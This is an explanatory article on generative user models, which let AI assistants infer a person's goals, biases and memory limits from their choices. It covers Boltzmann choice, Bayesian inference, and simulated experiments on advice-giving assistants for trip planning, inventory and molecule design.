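# Generative user models for AI assistance: inferring a person's goals, reasoning and limits

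## What a generative user model is

A generative user model predicts a person's actions by modeling how they result from the person's goals, beliefs about a task, and limits in memory, planning and attention. An AI assistant can use the model to work backward from the actions it has seen to the goals and limits that probably produced them. It can also use the model to predict how the person would react to help, such as a suggested edit or a reminder, before offering it.

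A generative model, in the older statistical sense, describes the process that produces some data, so it can also simulate such data. In a generative user model, the data are a person's choices. The model does not have to use the kind of generative AI that writes text and makes pictures. Papers also call these models "human models" or "agent models".

Assistants need a generative user model because people often cannot say what they want. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, use the example of an architect. Each house is for different clients, so past projects reveal little about the current goal. Much of that goal is tacit, and the architect could not write it as a formula. People also cannot report their own biases, since they are mostly unaware of them. The assistant therefore has to infer goals and biases from behaviour, which is ambiguous.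 For example, a person who passes over an option may dislike it or may never have thought of it.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "generative user model" comes from *Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design*, a proposal by De Peuter, Oulasvirta and Kaski (2021) that *AI Magazine* published in 2023. They argued that AI should cooperate with designers instead of automating their work, and that the hard part is inferring a designer's goals and then helping without getting in the way. Older user models stored what a person knew or liked, such as an online shop's profile of a customer's tastes. They wanted a model of the designer's thinking, which an assistant could use to infer the designer's utility and limits and to test its help before offering it to the designer. They tested the idea only on programs that simulate users.

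*Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind* (Çelikok, Peltola et al., 2019) sorts user models by how much agency they attribute to the person. At the lowest level, the system's builders specify in advance how the person will behave. At the second, the system learns a profile of the person's interests from the interaction, as many recommender systems do. At the third, the person is modelled as someone who plans, and at the highest, as someone who also takes into account that the assistant adapts to them.

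Çelikok and colleagues tested the top level on ten real people, which is rare in this literature. In a version of Twenty Questions, each participant chose a word and answered yes or no when the AI asked whether other words were relevant to it. One version of the AI treated each answer as a plain report of relevance. The other allowed for the possibility that the person was answering to steer its next question. Participants played 20 target words with each version and did noticeably better with the second, and the difference was statistically significant after 12 questions. The study was small, and it bears on what people expect of an assistant but doesn't address memory or attention.

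### The task as a decision process

A user model needs a description of the task, usually a Markov decision process. This has a set of states (how things stand, such as the current draft of a house design), a set of actions (the changes the person could make), and a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state. It also has a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. AI papers mostly call this the reward function. When a task takes many steps, the value of an action includes the utility of what it makes possible later, often discounted for delay.

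De Peuter and Kaski give the assistant everything in this description except the person's utility function. Instead, the assistant gets a family of candidate functions that includes the person's own. This is a strong assumption outside simulations, because someone has to write down the states and the candidates beforehand. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also raises the philosophical objection that assigning each outcome a single number assumes a person can rank all outcomes against each other, which people who hold values they cannot trade off are unable to do. A utility function is probably good enough for planning a day out.

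### From utility to choice

Perfectly rational people would always take the best option. Real people do not, so most user models start from the Boltzmann choice rule, which makes better options more likely without making them certain:

p(choose a) = exp(β × U(a)) / [the sum of exp(β × U(b)) over all options b]

U is the utility of an option, or its long-run value where the task has many steps. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. If two options have utilities 2 and 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better one with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88, and a person with β = 3 picks it with probability 0.998.

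The Boltzmann rule has several independent justifications. It satisfies an axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which states that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the rule from satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough. If all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best by a certain amount on average, the Boltzmann distribution is the one that adds no other assumptions. A larger average shortfall means a lower β.

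The rule's weakness is that it treats every departure from the best choice as noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the rule captures a failure to optimise but not improvement with experience, which a modeller has to add separately. Human errors also have patterns. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, people fear losses more than they value equal gains, and they misjudge small probabilities. Laidlaw and Dragan argue in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) that if the rule cannot explain people's actions when the observer knows their goal, an observer who relies on it cannot infer the goal from their actions.

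### Running the model backward

Bayes' rule turns a model that predicts actions into a method for inferring their causes:

p(goal, limits | actions) = p(actions | goal, limits) × p(goal, limits) / p(actions)

The last factor in the numerator is the prior, the probability of each combination of goal and limits before the assistant has seen anything. The first factor is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal and those limits would have acted as this one did. The user model supplies this likelihood, which is why *Modeling needs user modeling* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2023) describes user models as likelihood functions. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each combination given the evidence. The denominator makes these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a goal alone is the sum of the posterior over all the limits that could go with it.

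An invented example shows what modeling a person's limits adds. Someone planning a trip picks a nearby gallery over a distant museum. Before we see this choice, there is a 50% chance that they prefer museums to galleries and, independently, a 50% chance that they never consider distant places. Their preferred option has utility 2, the other has utility 0, and β is 1, so someone who considers both picks the preferred one with probability 0.88 and the other with probability 0.12.

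A goals-only model assumes that the person weighed both places. Its posterior for "prefers museums" is

(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.88) = 0.12

A joint model has four kinds of person to keep track of, each with prior 0.25. The two kinds who never consider distant places pick the gallery with certainty, whatever they like, because for them it is the only option. The equal priors cancel, and the posterior for "prefers museums" is

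(0.12 + 1) / (0.12 + 1 + 0.88 + 1) = 1.12 / 3 = 0.37

After one choice of a gallery, the first model puts nearly all its probability on "does not like museums", while the second moves from 50% to 37% and shifts much of its probability to the limit.

Next the person chooses between a museum and a gallery that are both close by, and picks the museum. Distance doesn't affect this choice, so its probability is 0.88 for a museum lover and 0.12 for a gallery lover. In the goals-only model the two choices cancel out. The product is 0.12 × 0.88 for a museum lover and 0.88 × 0.12 for a gallery lover, so the probability that the person loves museums is 50%. In the joint model the four products are 0.105, 0.88, 0.105 and 0.12, which sum to 1.21. The two museum-loving kinds account for 0.985 of this sum, or 81%. The two kinds who ignore distant places account for 1.00, or 83%.

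| Kind of person | Chance of first choice | Chance of second choice | Posterior after first | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers museums, considers distant places | 0.12 | 0.88 | 4% | 8.7% |
| Prefers museums, ignores distant places | 1 | 0.88 | 33% | 72.8% |
| Prefers galleries, considers distant places | 0.88 | 0.12 | 29% | 8.7% |
| Prefers galleries, ignores distant places | 1 | 0.12 | 33% | 9.9% |

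Changing β would not fix the goals-only model, which cannot represent that the two choices differed because of distance. For any β, the choices count equally in opposite directions, so the answer stays at 50%.

### Running it forward

The same posterior now predicts what the person will do next. Suppose the assistant offers another nearby gallery and another distant museum without comment. To pick the museum, the person must consider distant places, which has a probability of 17% under the joint model, and then choose the museum over the gallery. The probability of both is 9%. If the assistant instead asks "have you considered the museum?", and the question is enough to make the person consider it, the probability that they pick it rises to 0.81 × 0.88 + 0.19 × 0.12, or about 74%. The goals-only model predicts 50% in both cases, so under that model the question has no effect. De Peuter and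 Kaski built an assistant that gives advice of this form and tested it on simulated day-trip planners, among others.

These numbers depend on the prior. If only one person in ten ignores distant places, the joint model gives "prefers museums" a probability of 63% after the same two choices, instead of 81%. The numbers also depend on the model's designer having thought to include distance as a limit.

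*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) shows how a robot can misjudge what a person wants when it is wrong about which options they considered. In one example, a shopper notices only one of two packs of peanuts, the expensive one in flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. In one of the paper's simulations, which involved no real people, the stand-in for the human considered only routes that ended at a goal square, so it walked through lava to reach it. The robot assumed that the human had also considered a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, and it inferred badly wrong utilities.

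Economists met this problem when studying what people buy. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018) finds that the standard model of choice fails to identify preferences when people do not consider every option. *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) gives conditions under which an observer can recover both the preferences and the pattern of consideration. One important condition is variation that affects some options and not others. The second choice in the museum example helps for the same reason, because the museum moved closer while the person's taste stayed the same. Without such variation or further assumptions, more data may not help. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that, in general, an observer cannot separate a person's goals from their limits using behaviour alone.

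### Elicitation, demonstrations and games

Methods for learning what a person wants are much older than the term "generative user model". The most direct is preference elicitation, in which the system asks questions, usually which of two options the person prefers. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the system instead observes demonstrations and looks for a utility function that would make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly so. Jeon and colleagues show that the two methods have the same mathematical form, in which the person makes a Boltzmann choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set is the two options the system shows the person, but in a demonstration it is everything the person could have done, which the system has to guess and may get wrong.

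In an assistance game the person is a player as well as a source of data. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward, which only the human knows at the start. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A human who values a paperclip at 0.55 and a staple at 0.45 would make two paperclips if acting alone. A robot that starts from an even prior over tastes and reads this as ordinary optimal behaviour then makes 90 more paperclips, worth 49.5 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, they lose 0.1 on their own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*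 (2026) keeps the same basic set-up and explains that the human's best action depends on what the robot currently believes, because those beliefs affect what the robot does.

These earlier methods differ from the 2021 proposal mostly in how they treat error. De Peuter and Kaski observe that assistance games and closely related methods treat the person's utility function as unknown but assume that everything else that determines the person's behaviour, including biases, is known in advance. A generative user model treats the biases as unknown too. The assistant learns about them while it helps, so it can focus on whatever uncertainty matters for the next piece of advice.

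### Computational rationality

If modellers can add limits freely, they can explain almost any behaviour by inventing a limit that would produce it. Much of the work on user models uses computational rationality to constrain this freedom. *Computational Rationality* (Lewis, Howes and Singh, 2014) starts from the question of what a rational agent should do with the mental machinery it has. A theorist specifies a bounded machine, an environment to which it has adapted, and a utility function, then works out which of the programs the machine could run would do best, and takes that program's behaviour as the prediction. The bounds can be limits of memory, noise in perception or movement, or the time that elementary mental steps take. Lewis and colleagues use this optimisation as a theoretical tool and do not claim that people carry it out in their heads.

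Forgetting, for example, may look like a defect in a laboratory test, but it suits the world people live in because the chance of needing a piece of information again falls over time. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) applies the same thinking to someone who looks for a mislaid phone in several places that seem irrelevant to an onlooker. The plain Boltzmann rule treats these choices as noise, whereas the paper explains them as a sensible search given a faulty memory of where the phone was. This explanation also suggests that a reminder would help.

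The theory does not determine which machine a given person is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models of this family over a catalogue of known biases, which will always have gaps, and over learning biases without constraints, which could fit the data with absurd ones. That seems right, but the modeller still has to decide which bounds to include, and a person whose real limit is left out will still be misread, as the peanut buyer was.

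### What a user model may need to contain

No published model includes all of the following, and few tasks would call for it.

- Goals, which the person may be unable to state. Çelikok, Murena and Kaski give the case of a chemist who cannot list every property that a new drug should have.
- Beliefs about the task, which may be false. Someone with a wrong map takes wrong turns for good reasons.
- Memory of what has happened so far, and how fast it fades.
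- Planning depth, meaning how many steps ahead the person looks and which possibilities they leave out as too unlikely.
- Ability to judge proposals. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, note that a programmer may turn down a sweeping rewrite of their code because it would take too long to check, and accept a smaller patch that does less. Their model has separate parameters for what the person prefers and for how hard distant proposals are to evaluate, and each acceptance or rejection updates the assistant's beliefs about both.
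- Expectations about the assistant. A viewer may hold back a "like" on a video they enjoyed because they do not want fifty more of the same. A contribution to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes to treat feedback in general this way, as something people give in order to change the system.

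## Advising a designer whose goals and biases are unknown

The 2021 proposal described an assistant for designers who cannot state their goals. De Peuter and Kaski built one, using a method they call AI-advised decision-making. At each step of the design, the assistant suggests one change, and the person either takes it or does something else. The assistant has no record of the person's earlier work, so it has to learn their goals and biases during the job.

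Designers have trouble stating their goals partly because the goals are still forming. Çelikok and colleagues point out that current drug-design tools make chemists specify the properties they want, even though chemists cannot list them all. If a chemist leaves out a property or describes it loosely, the software can take a shortcut, such as proposing a molecule that fits the written goal but that the chemist does not want. Goals also change during the work. De Peuter explains in Aalto University's *Next-gen AI designers won't crush human creativity* that designers work in stages, going back and forth between the design and what they want from it.

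### Why the assistant advises instead of acting

The usual alternative is automation, in which a program learns the person's utility function and then makes the design itself. De Peuter and Kaski point out that such a program has to be more cautious than an adviser, because nobody is there to stop a bad decision.

Suppose a change has a 60% chance of pleasing the designer, for a gain of 1 unit of utility, and a 40% chance of displeasing them, for a loss of 2. If the assistant makes the change itself, the expected result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so it should leave the design alone. If it instead suggests the change to a designer who can tell whether they like it, the expected gain is 0.6, because they will reject the change if they don't. An adviser can therefore propose changes that an automated designer should not make. The size of the gain depends on the designer's judgement. If they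 accept bad suggestions 30% of the time, it falls to 0.36, and if they accept them more than 75% of the time, the assistant should not suggest the change.

De Peuter and Kaski also favour advice because it leaves the person in control, which they consider a minimum requirement where safety is a concern. Designers may also value control for its own sake. Aalto University mentions earlier research in which AI helped people find better interaction techniques for virtual reality, but the participants felt that it compromised their creativity and their control of the process.

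### How the user model responds to advice

To choose good advice, the assistant has to predict what the person will do after hearing it. The user model breaks this reaction into four steps:

1. The person estimates the long-run value Q of each action by looking a few steps ahead. They do this in their own version of the task, which may leave out options or contain mistakes, and this is where biases such as anchoring come in.
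2. They pick an action *a* by the Boltzmann choice rule, with reliability β₁.
3. They compare *a* with the advised action *a′* and switch to it with probability σ(β₂[Q(*a′*) − Q(*a*)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).
4. In design tasks, they compare the result with doing nothing, using the same switching rule.

The switching rule is the Boltzmann rule for two options. If the advice is exactly as good as the person's own idea, they switch half the time. The reliability β₂ is separate from β₁ because comparing two options is easier than finding the best of a hundred. In the day-trip experiment described below, De Peuter and Kaski set β₂ to ten times β₁.

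That factor of ten means the modelled person is poor at finding good options but good at recognising them, so good advice has a large effect on their choices and bad advice has very little. Suppose someone values a gallery at 0.4, a park at 0.3 and a market at 0.2. With β₁ = 2, they choose almost at random without advice, picking the gallery 40% of the time and the market 27%. With β₂ = 20, suggesting the gallery raises its probability to 96%, while suggesting the market raises its probability to only 32%. If β₂ were 2, like β₁, suggesting the market would raise its probability to 58%.

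This imagined person also judges each suggestion only by their own estimate of its value, and infers nothing from the assistant having made it. A real person might think the assistant has probably noticed something they missed, or might distrust it.

### Learning tastes and biases together

The user model has two sets of unknowns, the parameters of the person's utility function and their bias parameters. The assistant tracks a joint posterior over both with a particle filter. Each particle is one complete hypothetical person, for example someone who likes art and gardens, minds high prices and refuses to go far. After every response, the assistant updates the weight of each particle:

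new weight ∝ old weight × p(response | advice, this hypothetical person)

Particles that predicted the response gain weight and the others lose it.

As in the earlier museum example, a refusal can reflect a taste or a limit, and what the assistant can infer about one depends on what it knows about the other. Suppose the assistant suggests a distant gallery, and there is a 50% chance that the person refuses all distant places. Otherwise, they accept with probability 0.9 if they like galleries and 0.1 if they do not. If the assistant already knows that they like galleries, a refusal raises the probability that they refuse all distant places from 50% to 91%. If the assistant starts with a 50% probability that they like galleries, the same refusal raises the probability that they refuse all distant places to only 67%, and lowers the probability that they like galleries to 37%.

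The model keeps the person's utility parameters fixed for the whole task, but people's goals change as they work, which is one of the reasons for building design assistants. None of the assistant's particles represents a person whose goals change, so a designer who develops a new taste halfway through would appear inconsistent.

### Choosing what to suggest

From the assistant's side, giving advice is a decision problem of its own. Its actions are the suggestions it can make, and its reward is the person's utility. It can only affect the design through the person, so the chance that advice *a′* moves the design from state *s* to state *s′* is

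p(*s′* | *s*, *a′*) = the sum over actions *a* of p(person does *a* | *s*, *a′*) × p(*s′* | *s*, *a*)

The user model supplies the first factor and the task supplies the second. But the first factor depends on who the person is, which the assistant does not know.

De Peuter and Kaski handle this with a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that runs many simulated futures and keeps the average result of each option. Before every simulation, their algorithm draws one hypothetical person from the posterior. It then plays out a series of suggestions and that person's responses, and scores the outcome by that person's own utility function. To decide which suggestion to try next in a simulation, it picks the one with the highest value of

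average result so far + c × √(log N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have reached this point and n is the number that tried this suggestion. The second term is large for suggestions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how much this counts.

The method also accounts for what the assistant will learn from a response. Suppose the search tries suggesting the distant gallery. The simulated futures split into two branches, one where the person accepts and one where they refuse. Most of the hypothetical people in the refusal branch are ones who refuse distant places, so the best next suggestion there is something nearby. In the acceptance branch, it may be another distant place. The average result for suggesting the gallery includes the benefit of this better-informed next suggestion. A suggestion that everyone would answer the same way has no such benefit, but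 its immediate gain may still make it the best choice.

In the day-trip experiment, the search looked only two suggestions ahead, so it accounted for how one response would inform the next suggestion but not later ones. Even so, it ran 750,000 simulations per suggestion. A run of about 30 interactions took roughly ten hours of processor time, or about 20 minutes per suggestion, which is much too slow for a working designer.

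### Planning a day trip

In the first experiment a simulated user chose which of 100 places to visit in a day. Each place had a location, a visiting time, an admission price and some of 20 possible topics. The user could add or remove one place at a time, and the software worked out the shortest walking route. Once a trip ran over 12 hours, the user could only remove places.

A trip's utility was its enjoyment score multiplied by its price score. For enjoyment, each place's visiting time was multiplied by the fraction of its topics that interested the user, and the total was divided by 12 hours. An hour at a place with two topics, one of which interested the user, added 30 minutes / 720 minutes, or about 0.04. The price score was near 1 for cheap trips and fell steeply around the user's price limit. With a limit of 140 and the spread used in the experiment, a trip costing 130 had a price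 score of 0.84 and one costing 160 had a price score of 0.02.

These users could only judge by eye how a new stop would change the route. De Peuter and Kaski modelled this with a rule of thumb that people are known to use for such problems. About half the users also had an anchoring bias, meaning they resisted large changes to the current plan. They refused to add any place more than 500 metres from their route, even when the assistant suggested it. But each new stop changes the route, so a place that is too far away now may be within 500 metres later.

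De Peuter and Kaski compared the assistant with several alternatives:

- In the IRL baseline, a program watched the user plan alone for a number of steps and inferred both tastes and biases, using the same user model. It then cleared the trip and designed a new one itself.
- In the preference-learning baseline, the program asked the user to choose between pairs of complete day trips. It selected the pairs that it expected to be most informative, and then designed the trip.
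- Partial automation did the planning itself but could hand control back to the user for a step when it was too uncertain. This stood in for earlier work on assistance games, with the inference of biases added.
- The user also planned alone, without any help.

They also tried a hybrid assistant that could either give advice or change the trip directly.

The measure was the utility of the trip after a given number of interactions, counting each user action and each answered question as one. Over 75 runs, each with new places and a new user, advice alone significantly outperformed every baseline from 18 interactions onward, and the hybrid did so from 8. Advice alone started slowly because the trip began empty and each interaction added at most one place, a limit that did not apply to the programs that did the planning themselves. Prices averaged about 10 and users' limits about 140, so a full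 trip had room for roughly a dozen places and took at least about a dozen steps to assemble by hand.

De Peuter and Kaski then repeated the experiment 50 times with users who had no anchoring bias, and told the assistant so. Advice alone beat all the baselines from 9 interactions onward, and letting the assistant make changes directly brought no significant advantage. Much of the hybrid's benefit in the main experiment therefore came from adding places that anchored users would have refused. Adding those places counts as an improvement in the simulation because De Peuter and Kaski defined the refusal as a bias, but a real tourist may turn down distant places because they dislike walking.

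After 11 interactions, the standard assistant, which inferred the user's anchoring bias, significantly outperformed both a version that assumed nobody was anchored and one that assumed everybody was. Inferring the bias made no difference before then, because the best early suggestions were interesting places nearby, which anchored users accept too.

*Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* had already included a demonstration of the day-trip task. In both studies the users were programs that followed the assistant's own user model, an advantage the assistant would not have with real people. De Peuter estimated for Aalto University that the help saved about a third of the designer's effort in the simulated task.

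### Managing an inventory

In the second experiment, also on simulated users, mistakes had immediate consequences. The user decided how much of each of three products to make at each of 50 steps, with a cap on total production. Sales brought a profit, unsold stock cost money to store, and running out meant losing future business. For example, a baker who runs out of croissants may permanently lose customers to a competitor.

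The simulated users could not plan with the full range of possible demand, so they planned for a single number:

expected demand = mean + θ × standard deviation

Users with a positive bias parameter θ were optimistic about demand, and those with a negative θ were pessimistic. If demand for a product averaged 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a user with θ = 1 planned for 3 and a user with θ = −1 planned for 1. The optimist tended to pay for storage, and the pessimist tended to run out of the product.

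The table gives results averaged over 20 runs. The last column shows how much of the gap each method closed between an unassisted user and a program that knew the true utility function.

| Method | Cumulative utility | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted user | 123.7 | 0% |
| Partial automation | 163.1 | 62% |
| IRL, then automation | 165.6 | 66% |
| Advice, assuming every user is pessimistic | 173.3 | 78% |
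| Advice plus automation | 175.0 | 80% |
| Advice, assuming no user is biased | 175.5 | 81% |
| Advice, assuming every user is optimistic | 179.9 | 88% |
| Advice, inferring the bias | 185.5 | 97% |
| Automation with the true utility function | 187.6 | 100% |

The assistant that inferred the user's bias gave significantly better advice than each version that assumed one. But even an assistant with a fixed and often wrong assumption about the bias closed more of the gap, on average, than automation did after learning from the user. Giving advice at all produced most of the benefit, a gain of more than 50 points, and inferring the bias added about 10 more.

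The IRL figure also comes from the best of several versions that De Peuter and Kaski tried. In that version, the program took over after 10 of the user's actions. Partial automation never handed control back in this task, so it learned nothing from the user.

The ranking changes if the user's time is scarce. With advice alone, the user has to act at all 50 steps. When De Peuter and Kaski counted only the user's actions, automating from the start, based on the prior alone, worked best for users who wanted to do very little. From 19 actions, the hybrid significantly outperformed the other methods, until advice alone overtook it at 50.

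### Why advice did better

De Peuter and Kaski attribute these results more to users' ability to ignore bad advice than to better inference. A bad change made directly, by contrast, stays in the design. In the day-trip task, their assistant ended up with less uncertainty about the user and a smaller average error in the inferred utility function than the automated baselines, but they consider the differences too small to explain its lead.

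The assistant misjudged its users' interests. With 20 topics there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of interests, but the particle filter held only 1,024 hypothetical people and never replaced them, so the real set was usually missing. As a result, the assistant was confident but wrong late in the task, as were the baselines. Users could reject the assistant's mistaken advice, whereas an automated designer acted on its own errors.

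Inference still made the advice better. In the day-trip task, the acceptance rate rose sharply over the first five interactions while the error in the inferred utility function fell. After two interactions, the assistant identified the bias parameters with 95% accuracy. The acceptance rate then held steady and dropped after about ten interactions, by which time most of the good places were already in the trip. The inference had not got worse, so a falling acceptance rate does not necessarily mean that an assistant understands someone less well.

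De Peuter and Kaski list several limits of their work, including the need to write down the possible utility functions in advance. They tested only suggestions of single actions, although an assistant could also steer a person's thinking in a general direction or use pictures to show why a suggestion is good. Apart from missing utility functions, they did not test the effects of errors in the user model, even though they think a perfect model of a person is unlikely. They also warn that an assistant with an accurate user model could exploit people's biases.

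### Do real people turn down bad advice?

The case for giving advice depends on people being able to recognise bad suggestions. The simulated users were good at this because De Peuter and Kaski gave them a high β₂. They acknowledge that some biases could lead people to follow bad advice, and that the assistant can allow for this only if its user model includes those biases.

Experiments with real people have had mixed results. In *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), participants played a game with short tips that an algorithm had worked out from earlier players. The tips significantly improved their performance. Compliance varied from tip to tip, and participants combined the tips with their own experience to find further strategies rather than following them blindly, which is roughly the behaviour the method needs.

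*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022) tested how people handle suggestions from a system that is sometimes wrong. Participants who were told which intermediate goal each recommended action was meant to serve avoided more bad suggestions than those who saw only the action. De Peuter and Kaski's assistant recommends actions without explaining them, so adding explanations might make it safer as well as more persuasive.

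In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices* (2023), real participants who searched through complex options with an AI helper still showed anchoring and framing effects, which predicted how well they chose. This supports modelling anchoring in some form, but not the specific assumption that people refuse everything beyond 500 metres.

Sound advice can do harm if people follow it only some of the time. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, give a small example. A person can go left for a safe reward of 0.5, or go right and choose again, this time between 1 for going right and −1 for going left. Without help, this person takes the safe 0.5, and would pick at random if they reached the second choice. The best plan is to go right twice, so an assistant that knows only the task suggests going right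 each time. If the person follows each suggestion with probability α, the expected reward is (1 − α)/2 + α². For α = 0.25 this is 0.44, which is worse than no help at all. The advice helps only when α is above one half. At lower values, a person who follows the first suggestion is too likely to ignore the second and choose at random.

Dieckow and Murena's assistant therefore estimates how often the person accepts advice and what they do when they don't, and uses both estimates to plan its suggestions. In a simulated grid world where users accepted at most 30% of suggestions, it significantly outperformed an assistant that always suggested the best move for the task. Overestimating users' willingness to accept advice was the most damaging error. De Peuter and Kaski's planner can avoid this error in principle, since it simulates how the person will respond to later suggestions, but only if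 its user model predicts those responses correctly. Dieckow and Murena leave tests with people to future work.

Another way to keep people involved is to let them choose from a restricted set of options. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had an AI select a subset of the possible actions at each step of a wildfire-fighting game, and the person chose from that subset. They tested this on 1,600 people and report that person and AI together did better than either alone. This is stronger evidence about real behaviour than a simulation offers. However, people cannot choose an action that the AI has removed, so they lose the protection against its mistakes that De Peuter and Kaski value most.

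### Designing molecules

This research group mentions drug design more often than any other application. De Peuter told Aalto University that building such an assistant is expensive, so it makes sense where people can use it repeatedly. The chemistry stays the same from one drug to the next, even when the goal differs. He does not expect anyone to use the method for handbags or cars, where each design is a one-off.

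Real chemists have tried related systems, but these don't infer their biases. Molecule generators need a scoring function, which chemists struggle to write. *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* (Sundin, Voronov and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem. The chemist specifies the properties that matter, their weights and a first guess at the good range for each. The program then shows the chemist molecules to mark as good or not good.

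The user model gives each property a score between 0 and 1, close to 1 inside the chemist's preferred range and falling off smoothly outside it. The weighted product of these scores is the probability that the chemist says "good". With two equally weighted properties that score 0.9 and 0.4, the probability is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. After every answer, the program uses Bayes' rule to update the limits of each range, and the generator produces new molecules to match. Sundin and colleagues tested the method in simulations and then demonstrated it with a human chemist.

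This program infers a chemist's tacit goal from their feedback, as De Peuter and Kaski's assistant does, but it treats the chemist's inner scoring function as fixed and has no parameters for anchoring, memory or planning. If a chemist rejects a molecule because it looks unfamiliar, the program will change its estimate of the properties they want.

In *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation*, Nahal, Menke and colleagues (2024) have chemists check a program's predictions about molecules, because a generator can find molecules that the program rates highly but that fail in the laboratory. The chemists confirm or reject the predictions and say how confident they are, and the program gives confident answers more weight when it retrains. The predictions became more accurate in simulations and in trials with several chemists. The system doesn't need to work out what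 the chemist wants here, because it uses the answers as evidence about the molecule. The chemists worked through *Metis*, an interface that can also learn a chemist's taste from likes and dislikes and pass it back to the generator.

*MolecularCanvas* (2026), a language-model assistant for chemists, relies instead on chemists to state their intentions. They can describe an overall goal, say which properties they prefer, mark changes to the current molecule's structure or point to other molecules as examples. This leaves the software much less to infer, and it suits chemists who know what they want. For those who don't, the system keeps a history of every change so they can compare directions and go back to earlier candidates.

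## Inferring how much a person remembers

In the day-trip experiment, the assistant needed only a few responses to detect anchoring. Forgetting is harder to infer because it shows only when the person needs something they have forgotten. In the example from Zhu and colleagues, the person who looks for a mislaid phone in odd places may have a poor memory, or may have a good memory and have forgotten only where the phone is. Their user model has separate unknowns for the person's forgetting rate, θ, which stays fixed, and the current contents of their memory, which change at every step.

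### How a faulty memory leads to odd choices

In the model, the search is a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning that the person cannot see the whole state. They know the layout of the house but not where the phone is. They therefore hold a belief, which gives each possible state a probability, and choose actions that make sense given that belief.

At each step, the person stores the newest observation in memory. A random process then alters or erases some of the stored observations, including old ones, at the rate θ. The person forms a belief from what remains in memory and picks an action using the Boltzmann choice rule.

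Someone with a perfect memory could update their belief one step at a time, because the old belief already sums up everything they saw before:

new belief in state *s* ∝ p(new observation | *s*) × [the sum over earlier states *s′* of p(*s* | *s′*, last action) × old belief in *s′*]

This shortcut fails when old memories can change, because the old belief still includes evidence that the person no longer has. Suppose the phone is equally likely to be in the kitchen or on the sofa, and a memory of putting it down is right 90% of the time. A person who remembers leaving it in the kitchen should think there is a 90% chance it is there. An hour later, the person has forgotten where they put it. With no new observation, the one-step update keeps the probability of the kitchen at 90%, but it should return to 50% because the person no longer has any reason to favor the kitchen.

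If the memory has instead changed to "sofa", the one-step update could treat the altered memory as a new observation. It would then count both versions of the same event and give the kitchen a probability of (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%. Someone who has only the altered memory would give the kitchen 10%.

Zhu and colleagues' user model avoids this by recomputing the belief at every step from the memory as it now stands:

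belief in state *s*ₜ ∝ the sum, over all possible earlier states, of p(*s*₀) × p(*õ*₀ | *s*₀) × the product over steps *i* = 1 to *t* of p(*õ*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ) × p(*s*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ₋₁, *ã*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *õ*ᵢ and *ã*ᵢ are the observation and action of step *i* as the person remembers them now. If the memory of step 3 changes at step 10, everything the person concluded from it changes too.

This formula assumes that the person trusts every memory. Their behaviour can still compensate for forgetting, because Zhu and colleagues compute the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, separately for each forgetting rate. A forgetful simulated user therefore acts as if they had learned through practice to look twice. A real person whose memory has recently got worse may not have made that adjustment, so the assistant could misjudge them.

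*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) models forgetting more simply. At each step, its simulated chart readers keep part of their belief, lose part of it, and let the rest spread to neighbouring values. This blurs the belief itself, so the one-step update still works. Blurring makes readers less certain, whereas an altered memory in Zhu and colleagues' model can make someone confidently wrong. When the decay rate rose above 0.2 in a bar-chart task, accuracy fell sharply for readers with a slow strategy, who had to remember intermediate results for longer.

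### Tracking the memory and the forgetting rate together

The assistant sees what the person sees and does, but it cannot see their memory or their forgetting rate. To infer both exactly, it would have to sum over every way the person's memory could have changed. Zhu and colleagues approximate this with a nested particle filter. Each outer particle is a possible forgetting rate with its own set of inner particles, which are possible versions of the person's memory.

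After each action, the filter does the following:

1. For every inner particle, it adds the observation the person had before acting, then lets the memory decay at the outer particle's rate.
2. It computes the belief that this memory would produce.
3. It works out how likely a person with that belief and that forgetting rate would be to take the action the assistant saw.
4. It multiplies the inner particle's weight by this probability.
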